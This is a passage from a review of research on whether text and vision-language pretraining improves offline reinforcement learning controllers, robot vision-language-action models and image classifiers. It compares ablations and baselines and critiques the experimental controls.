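Wang and colleagues also tried even simpler data. In one version every token is independent of the others. In two more, the model only has to repeat the current token or translate it with a fixed one-to-one code. These are the average final scores:

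| Pretraining data | Average score, 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Repeating the current token | 70.0 |
| Fixed one-to-one code | 70.4 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| Chain that depends on the last five states | 71.8 |
| Chain that depends on the last two states | 73.0 |
| Chain that depends on the last state | 73.6 |

The spread between seeds implies a standard error of about 0.4 points on each average, so Wikipedia's gain of 2.2 points and the chain's lead of 3.7 points over Wikipedia are both probably real. Pretraining on the chain also took a quarter as many updates as pretraining on Wikipedia and about 3% of the computing time. The lead of independent random tokens over Wikipedia is less certain, but even a tie would undermine the idea that language matters here.

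Nearly all of the benefit comes from the recordings of mixed quality, and Hopper medium-expert alone accounts for half of Wikipedia's total gain. On the four medium datasets, the average was 65.0 without pretraining, 65.1 with Wikipedia and 65.5 with the chain. Wikipedia pretraining lowered the score on four of the 12 datasets.

### What about the data matters?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on chains with a longer memory worked slightly worse, whereas it should have worked better if the benefit of text came from its long-range structure. Reid and colleagues had already found that showing the model 60 steps of behaviour instead of 20 did not help, with or without pretraining, so long memory may be of little use for running and hopping.

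A large vocabulary doesn't seem to matter either. Chains with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 states led to scores of 71.9, 73.6, 74.0, 72.9 and 72.4. Changing the temperature had a similarly small effect. The score was 71.7 at a temperature of 0.01, where a few states have nearly all the probability, and 71.9 at 100, where the chain is practically the same as independent random tokens.

The amount of pretraining had a modest effect. A thousand updates on the chain gave a score of 70.5, matching the score from pretraining on Wikipedia, and the score levelled off at around 74 after 40,000 updates.

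To test whether pretraining helps only by adding more training, Wang and colleagues gave the model without pretraining another 80,000 updates on the control data, the same number that the Wikipedia model had received on text. Its score rose to 70.7, slightly above the Wikipedia model's 69.9. So for control performance, 80,000 updates on Wikipedia helped no more than 80,000 further updates on the task. The model pretrained on the chain scored higher, at 73.6, after 120,000 updates in total, compared with 180,000 for the extended baseline, so some of the chain's benefit must come from something other than extra training.

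### The same gain in a network without attention

Wang and colleagues then tried synthetic pretraining on Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that doesn't use a transformer. CQL trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and to give low estimates to actions missing from the recordings. The network has only feedforward layers and takes one state and one action at a time, so it can't learn about sequences by attending to earlier positions.

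For pretraining, they invented a random world with 100 states and 100 actions, again using tables of softmax probabilities. They gave each state and action a fixed list of random numbers, the same length as in the real task. They then trained the network to predict the next state's numbers from the current state and action, which took about four minutes.

The average final score rose from 78.0 to 84.9, or to 85.6 with 1,000 states and actions. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the score rose from 35.9 to 66.2. An extra 100,000 updates of ordinary training, as many as the pretraining had used, did not help.

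Independent random data worked nearly as well, at 83.7, and a short derivation makes this result rather strange. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the list of states that followed the pair $(s,a)$ in the pretraining data. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their mean:

$$x^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\Delta(s,a)|} \sum_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} s'$$

When the data is independent, the next state does not depend on $s$ or $a$. With enough data, this mean is then the same for every pair, and the ideal network outputs the same list of numbers for every input. Training towards that constant function still produced most of the gain.

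Such a network has no obvious skill to carry over to running. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining moves the weights to a region where later optimisation goes more smoothly. Whatever the mechanism is, it can't depend on language, and in CQL it can't depend on attention either. A two-point gain from Wikipedia therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to language, though the same mechanism may not be what helps a transformer.

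### LaMo: larger gains from GPT-2

Shi and colleagues thought that earlier work had used language models badly. Their system, LaMo (Language Models for Motion Control), starts from GPT-2 but, unlike Reid and colleagues' method, freezes its weights and trains small LoRA matrices in the attention layers. This keeps the recordings from overwriting what the model learned from text. LaMo also keeps next-token prediction on Wikipedia text as a side task, with its loss weighted by 0, 0.1 or 1 depending on the control task.

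The remaining change is to the input layers. Where a Decision Transformer multiplies the state by a single matrix, LaMo uses two matrices with a nonlinear function (GELU) between them:

$$u(x_t) = W^{(1)}\, \text{GELU}\!\left(W^{(0)} x_t\right) + \omega(t)$$

The last term marks the time step. Shi and colleagues found that a single matrix was not enough to make good use of the pretrained layers, except on the Hopper, where they kept it.

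They were especially interested in tasks with sparse rewards, in which nearly every step earns no reward. In the Kitchen task, a simulated robot arm scores only when it completes a job such as opening the microwave. In Reacher2d, an arm must bring its fingertip close to a random target. Across the three full datasets for these tasks, LaMo averaged 47.9 and the Decision Transformer averaged 36.5.

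The gap widened with less data. When the same datasets were cut to between 1% and 50% of their recordings, LaMo averaged 31.1 and the Decision Transformer 16.7. On Walker2d with only 0.5% of the medium recordings, LaMo scored 66.9 and the Decision Transformer 16.7. One would hope to see transfer here, since a model that already has useful weights should need fewer examples.

With the full medium data for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, LaMo's advantage was smaller. It scored 63.3, against 57.9 for the baseline. IQL, a Q-learning method with 330,000 weights to LaMo's 128 million, scored 64.1. Part of LaMo's lead on the Kitchen task comes from the baseline getting worse late in training. LaMo led by 12 points over the last evaluations, but by fewer than five when Shi and colleagues averaged each method's three best checkpoints.

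They also reran Reid and colleagues' method with a network of GPT-2's size. It beat the Decision Transformer on the full medium data for the three bodies, 61.6 to 57.9, entirely because of a 14.5-point lead on the Hopper. It did much worse on the sparse-reward tasks (23.8 against 36.5) and on three Atari games (78.2 against 182.6). The method seems to have worked mainly on the benchmark it was developed on.

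### How much of LaMo's gain comes from text?

The main comparison is between networks of different sizes. LaMo has 128 million weights, of which 3.5 million are trainable, while the Decision Transformer has 7.3 million, all trainable. The input layers and fine-tuning methods also differ. The 11-point gap on sparse-reward tasks therefore measures the combined effect of pretraining and these other differences.

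In an appendix, Shi and colleagues provide the missing control, a version of LaMo with random weights in place of GPT-2's but otherwise identical. They tested it on nine sparse-reward datasets and 12 datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

| Network | Total weights | Sparse-reward average | Three-body average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 7.3 million | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| LaMo with random weights | 128 million | 31.6 | 54.0 |
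| LaMo with GPT-2's weights | 128 million | 36.7 | 58.8 |

About two thirds of the improvement over the Decision Transformer appears without any pretraining. Text-trained weights add about five points in each group. Individual comparisons are noisy because there are three seeds per dataset, but a five-point difference over a dozen datasets is unlikely to be due to chance.

The benefit varies by body, however. Pretraining added an average of 11 points on the Hopper, three on the Walker2d and almost nothing on the HalfCheetah, which means three quarters of the total gain came from the Hopper. The Hopper also accounted for much of the gain in the ChibiT experiments, so conclusions about control in general depend too heavily on results from this one-legged body.

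### Shuffled text against the Markov chain

The random-weight control still doesn't show that LaMo benefits from language, since pretraining on nonsense might also have added five points. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained two networks with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, one on WikiText and the other on WikiText with its tokens in random order. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each word but destroys grammar and meaning. Given a greeting to continue, the model trained on shuffled text produced mostly "the", "of", "to" and commas.

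Both models matched or beat the Decision Transformer but fell short of LaMo on some tasks. Shi and colleagues concluded that better language ability leads to better control.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. LaMo used the public version of GPT-2, which had learned from far more text than WikiText contains, so its lead over the shuffled model could come from longer training on more varied data. Comparing the two WikiText models isolates the effect of word order, and Shi and colleagues describe both models' results in the same terms. Matching the Decision Transformer is also a low standard, because LaMo's design meets it with random weights.

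The result probably doesn't contradict the Markov-chain experiments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of a three-layer network, so the control data could overwrite whatever pretraining had left there. Shi and colleagues froze 12 layers and allowed only low-rank changes, which makes the quality of the frozen weights more important. They also saw their largest gains with very few recordings. Meaningless data may well be enough to prepare a small network with plenty of recordings, while real text may help more when the network is large, mostly frozen and has few. A direct test would be to pretrain a GPT-2-sized network on the Markov chain for as long as possible and put it into LaMo.

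Some evidence suggests that the benefit to control does not keep growing as language ability improves. Shi and colleagues found little difference between two sizes of GPT-2 on most tasks. They also fine-tuned LLaMA, a much stronger language model from Meta, in several ways and saw no substantial improvement over the baseline, though they had limited computing power for these experiments.

### Retests from 2024 to 2026

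Researchers still commonly build controllers from text-trained models. In *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer*, Yang and Xu (2024) built a controller from DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million weights, and used it for tasks not seen in training. They compared it with Prompt-DT, a Decision Transformer that receives a short recording of the new task before it acts.

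Yang and Xu, who used three seeds, got mixed results from starting with text. With the better of two versions of their method, the total reward rose from 934 to 952 when the HalfCheetah had to run in a given direction, and from 396 to 412 for the Ant. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the reward fell from 692 to 528 for reaching a target and from 3,774 to 3,543 for picking up and placing an object. They suggested that the arm tasks may be too different from language. They also added a loss that helps the model tell tasks apart, so even the gains may not be due to the text. In their summary of earlier work, they describe Reid and colleagues' method as worse than a plain Decision Transformer.

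*DecisionLLM* (2026) compares text-trained and random weights more cleanly, using the same data and settings for both. On Maze2D, in which a controller steers a ball through a maze, the pretrained model earned higher returns and trained more steadily. The paper attributes this to sequence modelling and pattern recognition skills learned from text. But the same pattern would appear if any kind of pretraining made a large network easier to train. The identical settings may well also have put the random network at a disadvantage, as they did in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

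Some newer controllers also receive a written description of the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, built one around a frozen language model with LoRA. The same network processes the description, predicts rewards and next states, and chooses the actions. It outperformed earlier methods on tasks it had not seen in training. Because the descriptions name the goal and the relevant objects, these tasks share content with text, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether text-trained weights help with joint angles alone.

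Zhao and colleagues cite LaMo as showing that language models make effective controllers. That is a fair reading of the evidence for a large network that has to be adapted with few recordings. But the evidence doesn't show that language itself helps with hopping or running, because in the only experiments with 20 seeds, pretraining on a table of random numbers worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia. *DecisionLLM* doesn't contradict that result, because it compares text-trained weights with random ones, not with weights trained on meaningless data.

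Some recent systems use a language model's knowledge of physics more directly. In *ProDVI* (2026), GPT-5.5 writes programs that describe how a body moves, and part of a much smaller network learns from those programs before the network starts practising the task. This resembles Wang and colleagues' pretraining for CQL, but with an informed guess about the dynamics instead of a random world. The controller gets information about the task from the language model but inherits no text-trained weights.

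## How much does knowledge from text help robots and household agents?

Pretraining helps household agents and robots mainly with new instructions, new objects and new combinations of the two. It helps much less with familiar tasks, and robots still learn most of their movements from robot data. Household and robot tasks share content with text, unlike hopping and running, but the best-controlled experiment suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on what the words mean.

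### GPT-2 in a simulated house

Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to do chores in VirtualHome, a simulated home where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. A typical goal is to put two apples inside the fridge. They turned the goal and the agent's past actions into English sentences, and described each visible object by its name, state and position. The model uses this information to pick the next action, such as grabbing an apple. The simulator carries out the movement, so the experiment tests planning rather than motor skill.

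Familiar test goals came from the same distribution as the training goals. New goals paired things that had never appeared together. For example, plates and fridges both occurred in training, but no training goal put a plate in a fridge. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Version of the model | Familiar tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's weights, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Random weights, fully trained | 90.8 | 47.0 |
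| GPT-2's weights, frozen | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-2's weights, inputs averaged | 74.0 | 2.0 |

Pretraining added 11.2 points on new combinations but didn't help on familiar tasks, where the randomly initialised model did slightly better. The study's abstract reports a much larger gain of 43.6%, but that figure comes from comparing GPT-2 with older kinds of network, so it reflects differences in architecture as well as pretraining.

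### Scrambled words and averaged inputs

One explanation for the 11 points is that GPT-2 already knew what plates and fridges are. To test this, Li and colleagues randomly swapped the words in the vocabulary, so that "put one fork on the table" became "brought wise character trees fine yet". In another version, they replaced words with arbitrary numbers and trained a new embedding layer for them. These are the success rates on new combinations, by number of demonstrations:

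| Input | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.2 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| Scrambled words | 18.6 | 27.0 | 47.2 | 58.8 |
| Numbers | 18.0 | 18.8 | 45.5 | 57.8 |

Real English helped a little when demonstrations were scarce, but its advantage had disappeared by 5,000 demonstrations. With 20,000, the model given scrambled input still scored higher than the randomly initialised model, which scored 47.0. That baseline is fair for scrambled input too, since a model with random weights has no knowledge of word meanings to lose. The gain must therefore come from something in GPT-2's weights other than its knowledge of objects such as forks and tables.

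The scrambling left a lot of structure in place because each word always had the same substitute. The model could still match the fork in the goal to the fork in the room. GPT-2 had also learned from real English before it received the scrambled words. The experiment therefore doesn't show that language was necessary. Li and colleagues also did not test a model pretrained on meaningless data, although such pretraining had worked very well for controlling simulated bodies.

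The drop to 2.0% came from a version that averaged the words of the goal into one vector, and did the same with the history and the observations. Li and colleagues concluded that sequential input is important for generalisation. However, averaging removes word order but also blends the separate items together, so the model can no longer look up one object at a time. Shuffling the words while keeping them separate would have been a cleaner test of order.

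### How a vision-language-action model works

A real robot needs numerical commands for its arm and gripper many times a second, so choosing "grab apple" from a list isn't enough. The usual way to get these commands from a pretrained model is to build a vision-language-action model. This starts from a vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text together.

A vision encoder turns each camera image into a series of vectors. A transformer then processes these vectors and the words of the instruction as one sequence, often with the robot's joint positions.

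One way to get robot actions from a language model is to represent them as tokens. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes each action with eight numbers: whether to stop, how far to move the hand along three axes, how far to rotate it about three axes, and how far to open the gripper. Each continuous quantity is divided into 256 equal bins, and each bin has a token. An action then looks like "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255", and the model learns to produce it by ordinary next-token prediction. In *VLA-0* (2025), an unmodified vision-language model writes its actions as plain integers.

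Generating tokens one at a time is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. Many newer robots therefore have a separate action module, a smaller network that reads the transformer's internal vectors and outputs a chunk of future actions at once.

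These modules often use flow matching. During training, the program mixes a recorded chunk of actions $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action), and the module learns to predict the difference $A - \epsilon$. When the robot acts, the module starts from noise and moves a few steps in the predicted direction. If the noise is −0.2 and the right action is 0.6, the difference is 0.8, and four steps of 0.2 go from the noise to the action.

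### RT-2 and objects the robot had never handled

Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained RT-2 on web images and text, along with demonstrations from 13 robots in an office kitchen. They compared it with RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same robot data.

RT-2 and the model it was compared with did about equally well on instructions from the training data. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often on instructions that used ideas missing from the robot data, such as "move apple to 3" or "move the coke can to the person with glasses". But RT-2 was applying the picking and placing it already knew to new targets, and it learned no new movements from the web.

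The comparison with RT-1 exaggerates what pretraining contributes, because the largest RT-2 has 55 billion weights and RT-1 has 35 million. Brohan and colleagues also trained a five-billion-weight model from scratch, which did very badly. That model is closer in size to RT-2, but a network that large would be hard to train on robot data alone.

### Taking the pretraining away

Newer experiments repeat this comparison on public benchmarks. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built robot controllers from several vision-language models and trained three of them again from random weights. On Calvin, a simulator that gives the robot five instructions in a row, Qwen2.5-VL with three billion weights completed an average of 3.86 instructions with pretraining and 1.38 without. PaliGemma, a Google model of similar size, fell from 3.51 to 1.13. On the SimplerEnv benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL's success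 rate fell from 48% to 16% and PaliGemma's from 55% to 15%. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports much worse results from random weights on every benchmark tested.

The true effect is probably smaller, because Zhang and colleagues tried several learning rates only on pretrained models and then used the same settings for the randomly initialized ones. Rothermel and colleagues had shown in 2021 that this can badly distort a comparison.

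These experiments also can't show how much of the benefit comes from text, since the models had learned from images as well. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports a similar test with Wan, a model that generates video. Replacing its pretrained weights with random ones lowered success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, by 13 or 26 points depending on the training target. So removing pretraining can cause a large drop in video models as well as in vision-language models.

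Zhang and colleagues found that the visual part of the network needed the most adapting. Freezing the vision encoder during robot training reduced the number of completed tasks on Calvin by 1.0 to 3.0, while freezing the word embeddings reduced it by at most 0.2.

### Does a stronger starting model make a better robot?

Zhang and colleagues compared nine starting models and concluded that general ability predicts robot performance poorly. The correlation between a model's scores on general vision-language benchmarks and its success at controlling a robot was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO.

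The two negative correlations are weak evidence, because neither differs clearly from zero with nine models. Each SimplerEnv score also comes from only 96 trials, which gives a standard error of about five points. Calvin, with 1,000 sequences per model, is the most precise of the three benchmarks and the only one with a clear correlation. Even on Calvin, the larger model did no better. Qwen3-VL with two billion weights completed 4.14 tasks on average, and the version with 30 billion completed 4.08.

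Training a model to answer questions about robots didn't make it better at controlling them either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on questions about real robot recordings, which improved its answers to such questions by 60%. When used as a robot controller, it then completed on average 0.1 fewer tasks on the Calvin benchmark than without the fine-tuning. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports mixed results on real robots. The controller built on Gemma 4 did well on structured tasks, but only the one built on PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt.

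The strongest evidence in favour of bigger models came from *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), which froze vision-language models with between two billion and 552 billion weights and trained the same kind of action module on top of each. With five demonstrations per task on one part of LIBERO, success rose from 39% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest. With 50 demonstrations, the 32-billion and 552-billion models both reached 95%. When the researchers changed the objects or scenes after training, the largest model succeeded 45% of the time, and no other model exceeded 31%.

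Model size may not have caused this. The largest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, belongs to a different family from the others, and in one simulator it received 568 tokens per observation instead of 212. Among the smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL handled changed scenes worse than the two-billion-parameter version.

Differences in training help reconcile the two studies. Zhang and colleagues retrained every weight on full datasets, while Yu and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and saw some of their largest gains with few demonstrations. In LaMo, too, text-trained weights seemed to matter most when the network was mostly frozen and recordings were scarce.

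### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest numbers on motor skill. A controller that started from a general vision-language model succeeded in 13.3% of trials on 12 tasks. First teaching the model to predict action tokens raised the success rate to 20.8%. Starting instead from a complete controller, including an action module that had already learned 100 robot tasks, raised it to 39.7%, so earlier training on actions nearly tripled the rate.

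Yu and colleagues' real-robot test complicates this division a little. The robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The model with 2 billion weights succeeded in four of ten trials, and the one with 552 billion succeeded in nine. All the failures happened while inserting the plug, a step that seems to depend on motor skill. The larger model probably helped by judging positions more accurately from the camera images, since both action modules learned from the same demonstrations.

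A third controller succeeded in eight of ten trials. It was built on the much smaller π0.5, whose vision-language model had trained on a lot of robot data. Robot data therefore gave nearly the same improvement as hundreds of billions of extra weights. But ten trials per model is very few, and even the gap between nine and four successes is only borderline evidence of a real difference.

### Does robot training erase the inherited knowledge?

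A model can use its knowledge of the world only if that knowledge survives fine-tuning. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an apparently total loss after Qwen3-VL was trained on robot data alone. The model's score on POPE, a test of whether it can tell if a given object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the damage.

POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The near-zero score probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it may still have recognised the objects.

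Behaviour on the robot is better evidence. Driess and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told a robot running their earlier model π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of trash instead. They attribute this to the action module, which starts from random weights. During training, gradients (the values used to adjust each weight) pass from this module into the pretrained network and disrupt it.

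Their remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks those gradients. The pretrained network learns to predict the same actions as tokens, while still training on captions and questions about pictures. The action module trains separately, using the network's internal vectors as input, and it alone produces the movements when the robot acts. This improved instruction following. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. Training on web data helped most with objects missing from the robot data. On DROID, a public benchmark, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an error of 0.09, so the gain in overall success there is uncertain.

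Freezing the pretrained network would protect its knowledge completely, but Driess and colleagues' frozen version scored 0% at folding shirts. Yu and colleagues' frozen models did much better, though they had a large action module and were tested on different tasks.

Smaller changes to the weights are a compromise. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, describe the robot's actions in ordinary language, which makes the new data similar enough to the pretraining data that LoRA is sufficient. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, also found LoRA more reliable than full fine-tuning for preparing a model for robot control. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes repairing the model after training by merging parameters. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual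 Learning* (2026) reports on whether a robot keeps old tasks while learning new ones, which it could do even after losing the ability to answer questions.

### Learning from instructions without images

Robots may also ignore instructions because they can infer the expected movement from the camera image. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LA4VLA* with simple commands such as moving up or down. The robot's planned movement went in the commanded direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the command, but in only 35% when the image came from a recording of the opposite movement, so the model usually followed the image rather than the command.

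They solve this by hiding the images for part of the training. They cut 9,560 robot demonstrations into short segments, described each in a phrase such as "lower the object downward toward the target", and kept 33,116 segments after human checks. The model first learns to predict the movement from the phrase and the robot's joint positions alone, then learns the final tasks with images as usual. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a similar stage without images.

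To separate the effect of hiding images from the effect of extra data, Lin and colleagues also pretrained a model on the same segments with the images left in. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Pretraining on segments | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO (simulated) | Real robot | Real robot, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| With images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
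| Without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 | 67.5 |
| Both, mixed together | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 | 70.0 |

Hiding the images added about three points on MetaWorld and one on LIBERO, but 33 on the real robot. The real tasks included pressing one of four buttons. The starting scene was the same for every target, so the robot had to use the instruction to choose. This pattern suggests that most of the gain came from following instructions better. The evidence is not conclusive, because Lin and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the robot both chose the right target and moved correctly, and did not score the two separately. They also did not repeat the test with misleading images on the finished robots.

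The experiment gives little evidence about how much knowledge from web text helps. Even the model in the first row started from InternVL3, a pretrained vision-language model, and all of the other models' gains came from robot recordings with better labels.

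## Does text pretraining help with images and time series?

Text pretraining modestly improves image classifiers, and it clearly helps models that answer written questions about pictures. It gives almost no improvement on the standard benchmarks for forecasting, where a model predicts the next values of a series such as hourly electricity use. Text pretraining may help with series unlike those in the training data, but researchers still dispute this.

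### Connecting a text model to an image encoder

Many new robots use vision-language models that developers built by attaching an image encoder to a text-only language model. A small trained network converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take in place of word embeddings.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested how simple this connection can be. They froze GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, froze an image encoder as well, and trained only a linear map between them. With CLIP as the encoder, each picture becomes 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers. The map multiplies each vector $v_i$ by a matrix $P$:

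$$e_i = P v_i$$

Each result $e_i$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as GPT-J's word embeddings. GPT-J receives these 144 vectors followed by the words "A picture of", and completes the caption. The matrix was trained for 15,000 steps on captioned pictures.

A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix the directions in the encoder's output, but it can do little else. Suppose the encoder places small animals at one end of some direction and large ones at the other. The map can line this up with whatever direction separates "mouse" from "elephant" in GPT-J, but it can't sort the animals by size if the encoder hasn't done so. If a linear map is enough, the two networks must already arrange some of their information in compatible ways. (Whether this happens to all good predictors is a separate question, which comes later.)

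Merullo and colleagues compared image encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. BEIT was trained to fill in hidden patches of images, without words or labels. NFRN50 was trained to sort images into named classes, and CLIP was trained with full captions.

| Image encoder | Caption score | Names the right animal | Answers to visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
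| NFRN50 | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 with random weights | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |

BEIT's captions usually named a similar but wrong animal, which shared on average 62% of its listed properties (such as claws or stripes) with the right one. The overlap was about the same for CLIP's mistakes. So the map carried over coarse visual properties even from an encoder trained without language, but getting the exact name required an encoder that had learned from names.

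The visual question answering scores in the last column can overstate how much a model uses the picture. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 37% of the questions correctly without any picture, and adding CLIP's encoding of the picture raised that by only about three points.

These controls all change the image encoder. A randomly initialized GPT-J couldn't write a caption at all, so the experiment shows that the two networks are compatible but doesn't show that training on text makes a model better at vision. The same limit applies to *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025), which reports good results on visual puzzles from a frozen LLaMA2. Its image encoder was trained from scratch on the puzzles and could do part of the reasoning.

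### A language-model layer inside an image classifier

Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, removed language from the task altogether. They took the last block of LLaMA-7B (one attention layer and one feedforward layer), froze it, and placed it after the final block of a Vision Transformer. A trainable linear layer on each side adjusted the vector lengths. They then trained the rest of the classifier from scratch on ImageNet. For the middle of three network sizes, they also tried several alternatives to the frozen block:

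| Added to the classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.1 |
| Frozen LLaMA block | 80.7 |
| The two linear layers without the block | 80.4 |
| LLaMA block, fine-tuned | 78.9 |
| Random block, trained | 76.9 |

Half of the 0.6-point gain came from the extra trainable layers. The other 0.3 points amount to about 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures.

Comparing LLaMA's block with the random block, which scored 76.9%, probably overstates the value of LLaMA's weights. Pang and colleagues trained the random block but froze LLaMA's, and training LLaMA's block lowered its score by 1.8 points. When both blocks were trained, text pretraining added 2.0 points. They did not test a frozen random block, which would be a fair comparison for LLaMA's frozen block, and Lu and colleagues had already found that frozen random layers can be quite effective.

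Still, the frozen LLaMA block also beat both alternatives at classifying 3D point clouds, predicting vehicle paths and answering questions about 3D scenes. The margins were small, but luck is a less likely explanation because the order was the same across tasks.

The size of the source model also seemed to matter. In shorter training runs, blocks from the two smallest versions of OPT, another family of language models, lowered accuracy from 75.3% to below 72%, while a block from the largest raised it to 76.3%. Pang and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the two small blocks because training was unstable at the normal rate, and this change may account for part of the drop.

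### Learning labels that mean nothing

Luo and Shen found that starting from text-trained weights improved a fully trained GPT-2's image classification by one to two points. They also gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels and measured how many each network could memorise. The text-trained GPT-2 memorised 93.9% of the labels, and the randomly initialised one memorised 34.2%.

Random labels contain no information about what a picture shows, so knowledge of the visual world can't explain this advantage. Text-trained weights seem to make the network easier to train, as the Markov-chain pretraining did for control. The randomly initialized GPT-2 may also just have trained badly. When Luo and Shen repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model, the advantage was 2 to 9 points on three sets of pictures.

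Copying GPT-2's weights into the transformer of DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, raised the network's average precision from 36.2 to 38.3, a fairly large gain for a task so far from text.

Text pretraining doesn't always help vision, however. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) describes an image encoder that learns by predicting captions. Starting it from the language model Qwen3-0.6B did not improve its visual features. The suggested reason is that a language model can already guess much of a caption from the earlier words, so it needs the picture less during training.

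### Which text prepares a model for pictures?

Han, Tong and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on this question in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025). They trained over 100 language models from scratch on controlled mixtures of text, then applied the same procedure to teach each one to use pictures.

Most of the models had three billion weights and learned from 30 billion tokens. Han and colleagues connected each one to a frozen image encoder through a small network, which they trained on a million captioned pictures. They then fine-tuned each model on 3.5 million instructions, about two million of them with pictures. They tested the models on 16 public benchmarks in four groups: general questions about pictures, questions that need outside knowledge (such as those about science diagrams), reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting and judging spatial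 relations.

The first experiment varied the amount of web text from zero to 100 billion tokens. Scores generally rose with more text. The model with no text is a randomly initialised baseline, so the gain over it counts as transfer by the usual measure. But the benchmark questions are in English, which a model without pretraining has to learn from the instructions, so some of the gain must come from understanding the questions better.

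Next they trained 16 models, each on a single source such as code, food, law or literature. The best models on vision-centric tasks, which all scored above 42%, were trained either on sources full of reasoning (code, mathematics and academic papers) or on ones that describe how things look (arts and food). Training on web pages gave the best results on general questions and on reading text in pictures.

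Sorting text by source is crude, since an academic paper can also describe a picture. Han and colleagues therefore had a 32-billion-parameter language model label 1,024-token passages from a pool of 300 billion tokens. The labels covered reasoning (code, mathematics or science) and visual description (objects, their attributes and their spatial relations), and a passage could receive several. The model labelled 97% of the code passages as reasoning, but only 10% of the web passages. It labelled about a third of the literature passages as visual.

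They then set the share of each category to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% while keeping the total at 30 billion tokens. Scores rose as the share of reasoning text increased to 75%. A small amount of visual description helped, but adding more brought little further benefit. Of the 30 blends they then tried, the best had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text, with an average score of 32.7.

I wouldn't rely much on those exact percentages. The worst of the 30 blends scored 30.7, so the scores span two points, and a blend with 70% reasoning scored 32.6. Han and colleagues used one random seed throughout. The results support using a lot of reasoning text with some visual description, but they don't show exactly which blend is best.

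### Separating perception from reasoning

Han and colleagues argue that text pretraining gives a model two separate visual abilities. It learns to perceive, such as noticing a small object or reading a sign, and to reason about what the picture contains.

The first evidence comes from comparing scores across 105 models. Models that did well on general questions tended to do well on reading text (a rank correlation of 0.37), and models that did well on knowledge questions tended to do well on vision-centric tasks (0.33). Correlations between the two pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. This pattern is consistent with two separate abilities, one behind each pair, but correlations this low leave most of the variation within each pair unexplained.

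More reasoning text improved performance on the reasoning-heavy tasks in nearly the same way with all three image encoders tested. On the perception tasks, the effect of adding it depended on the encoder.

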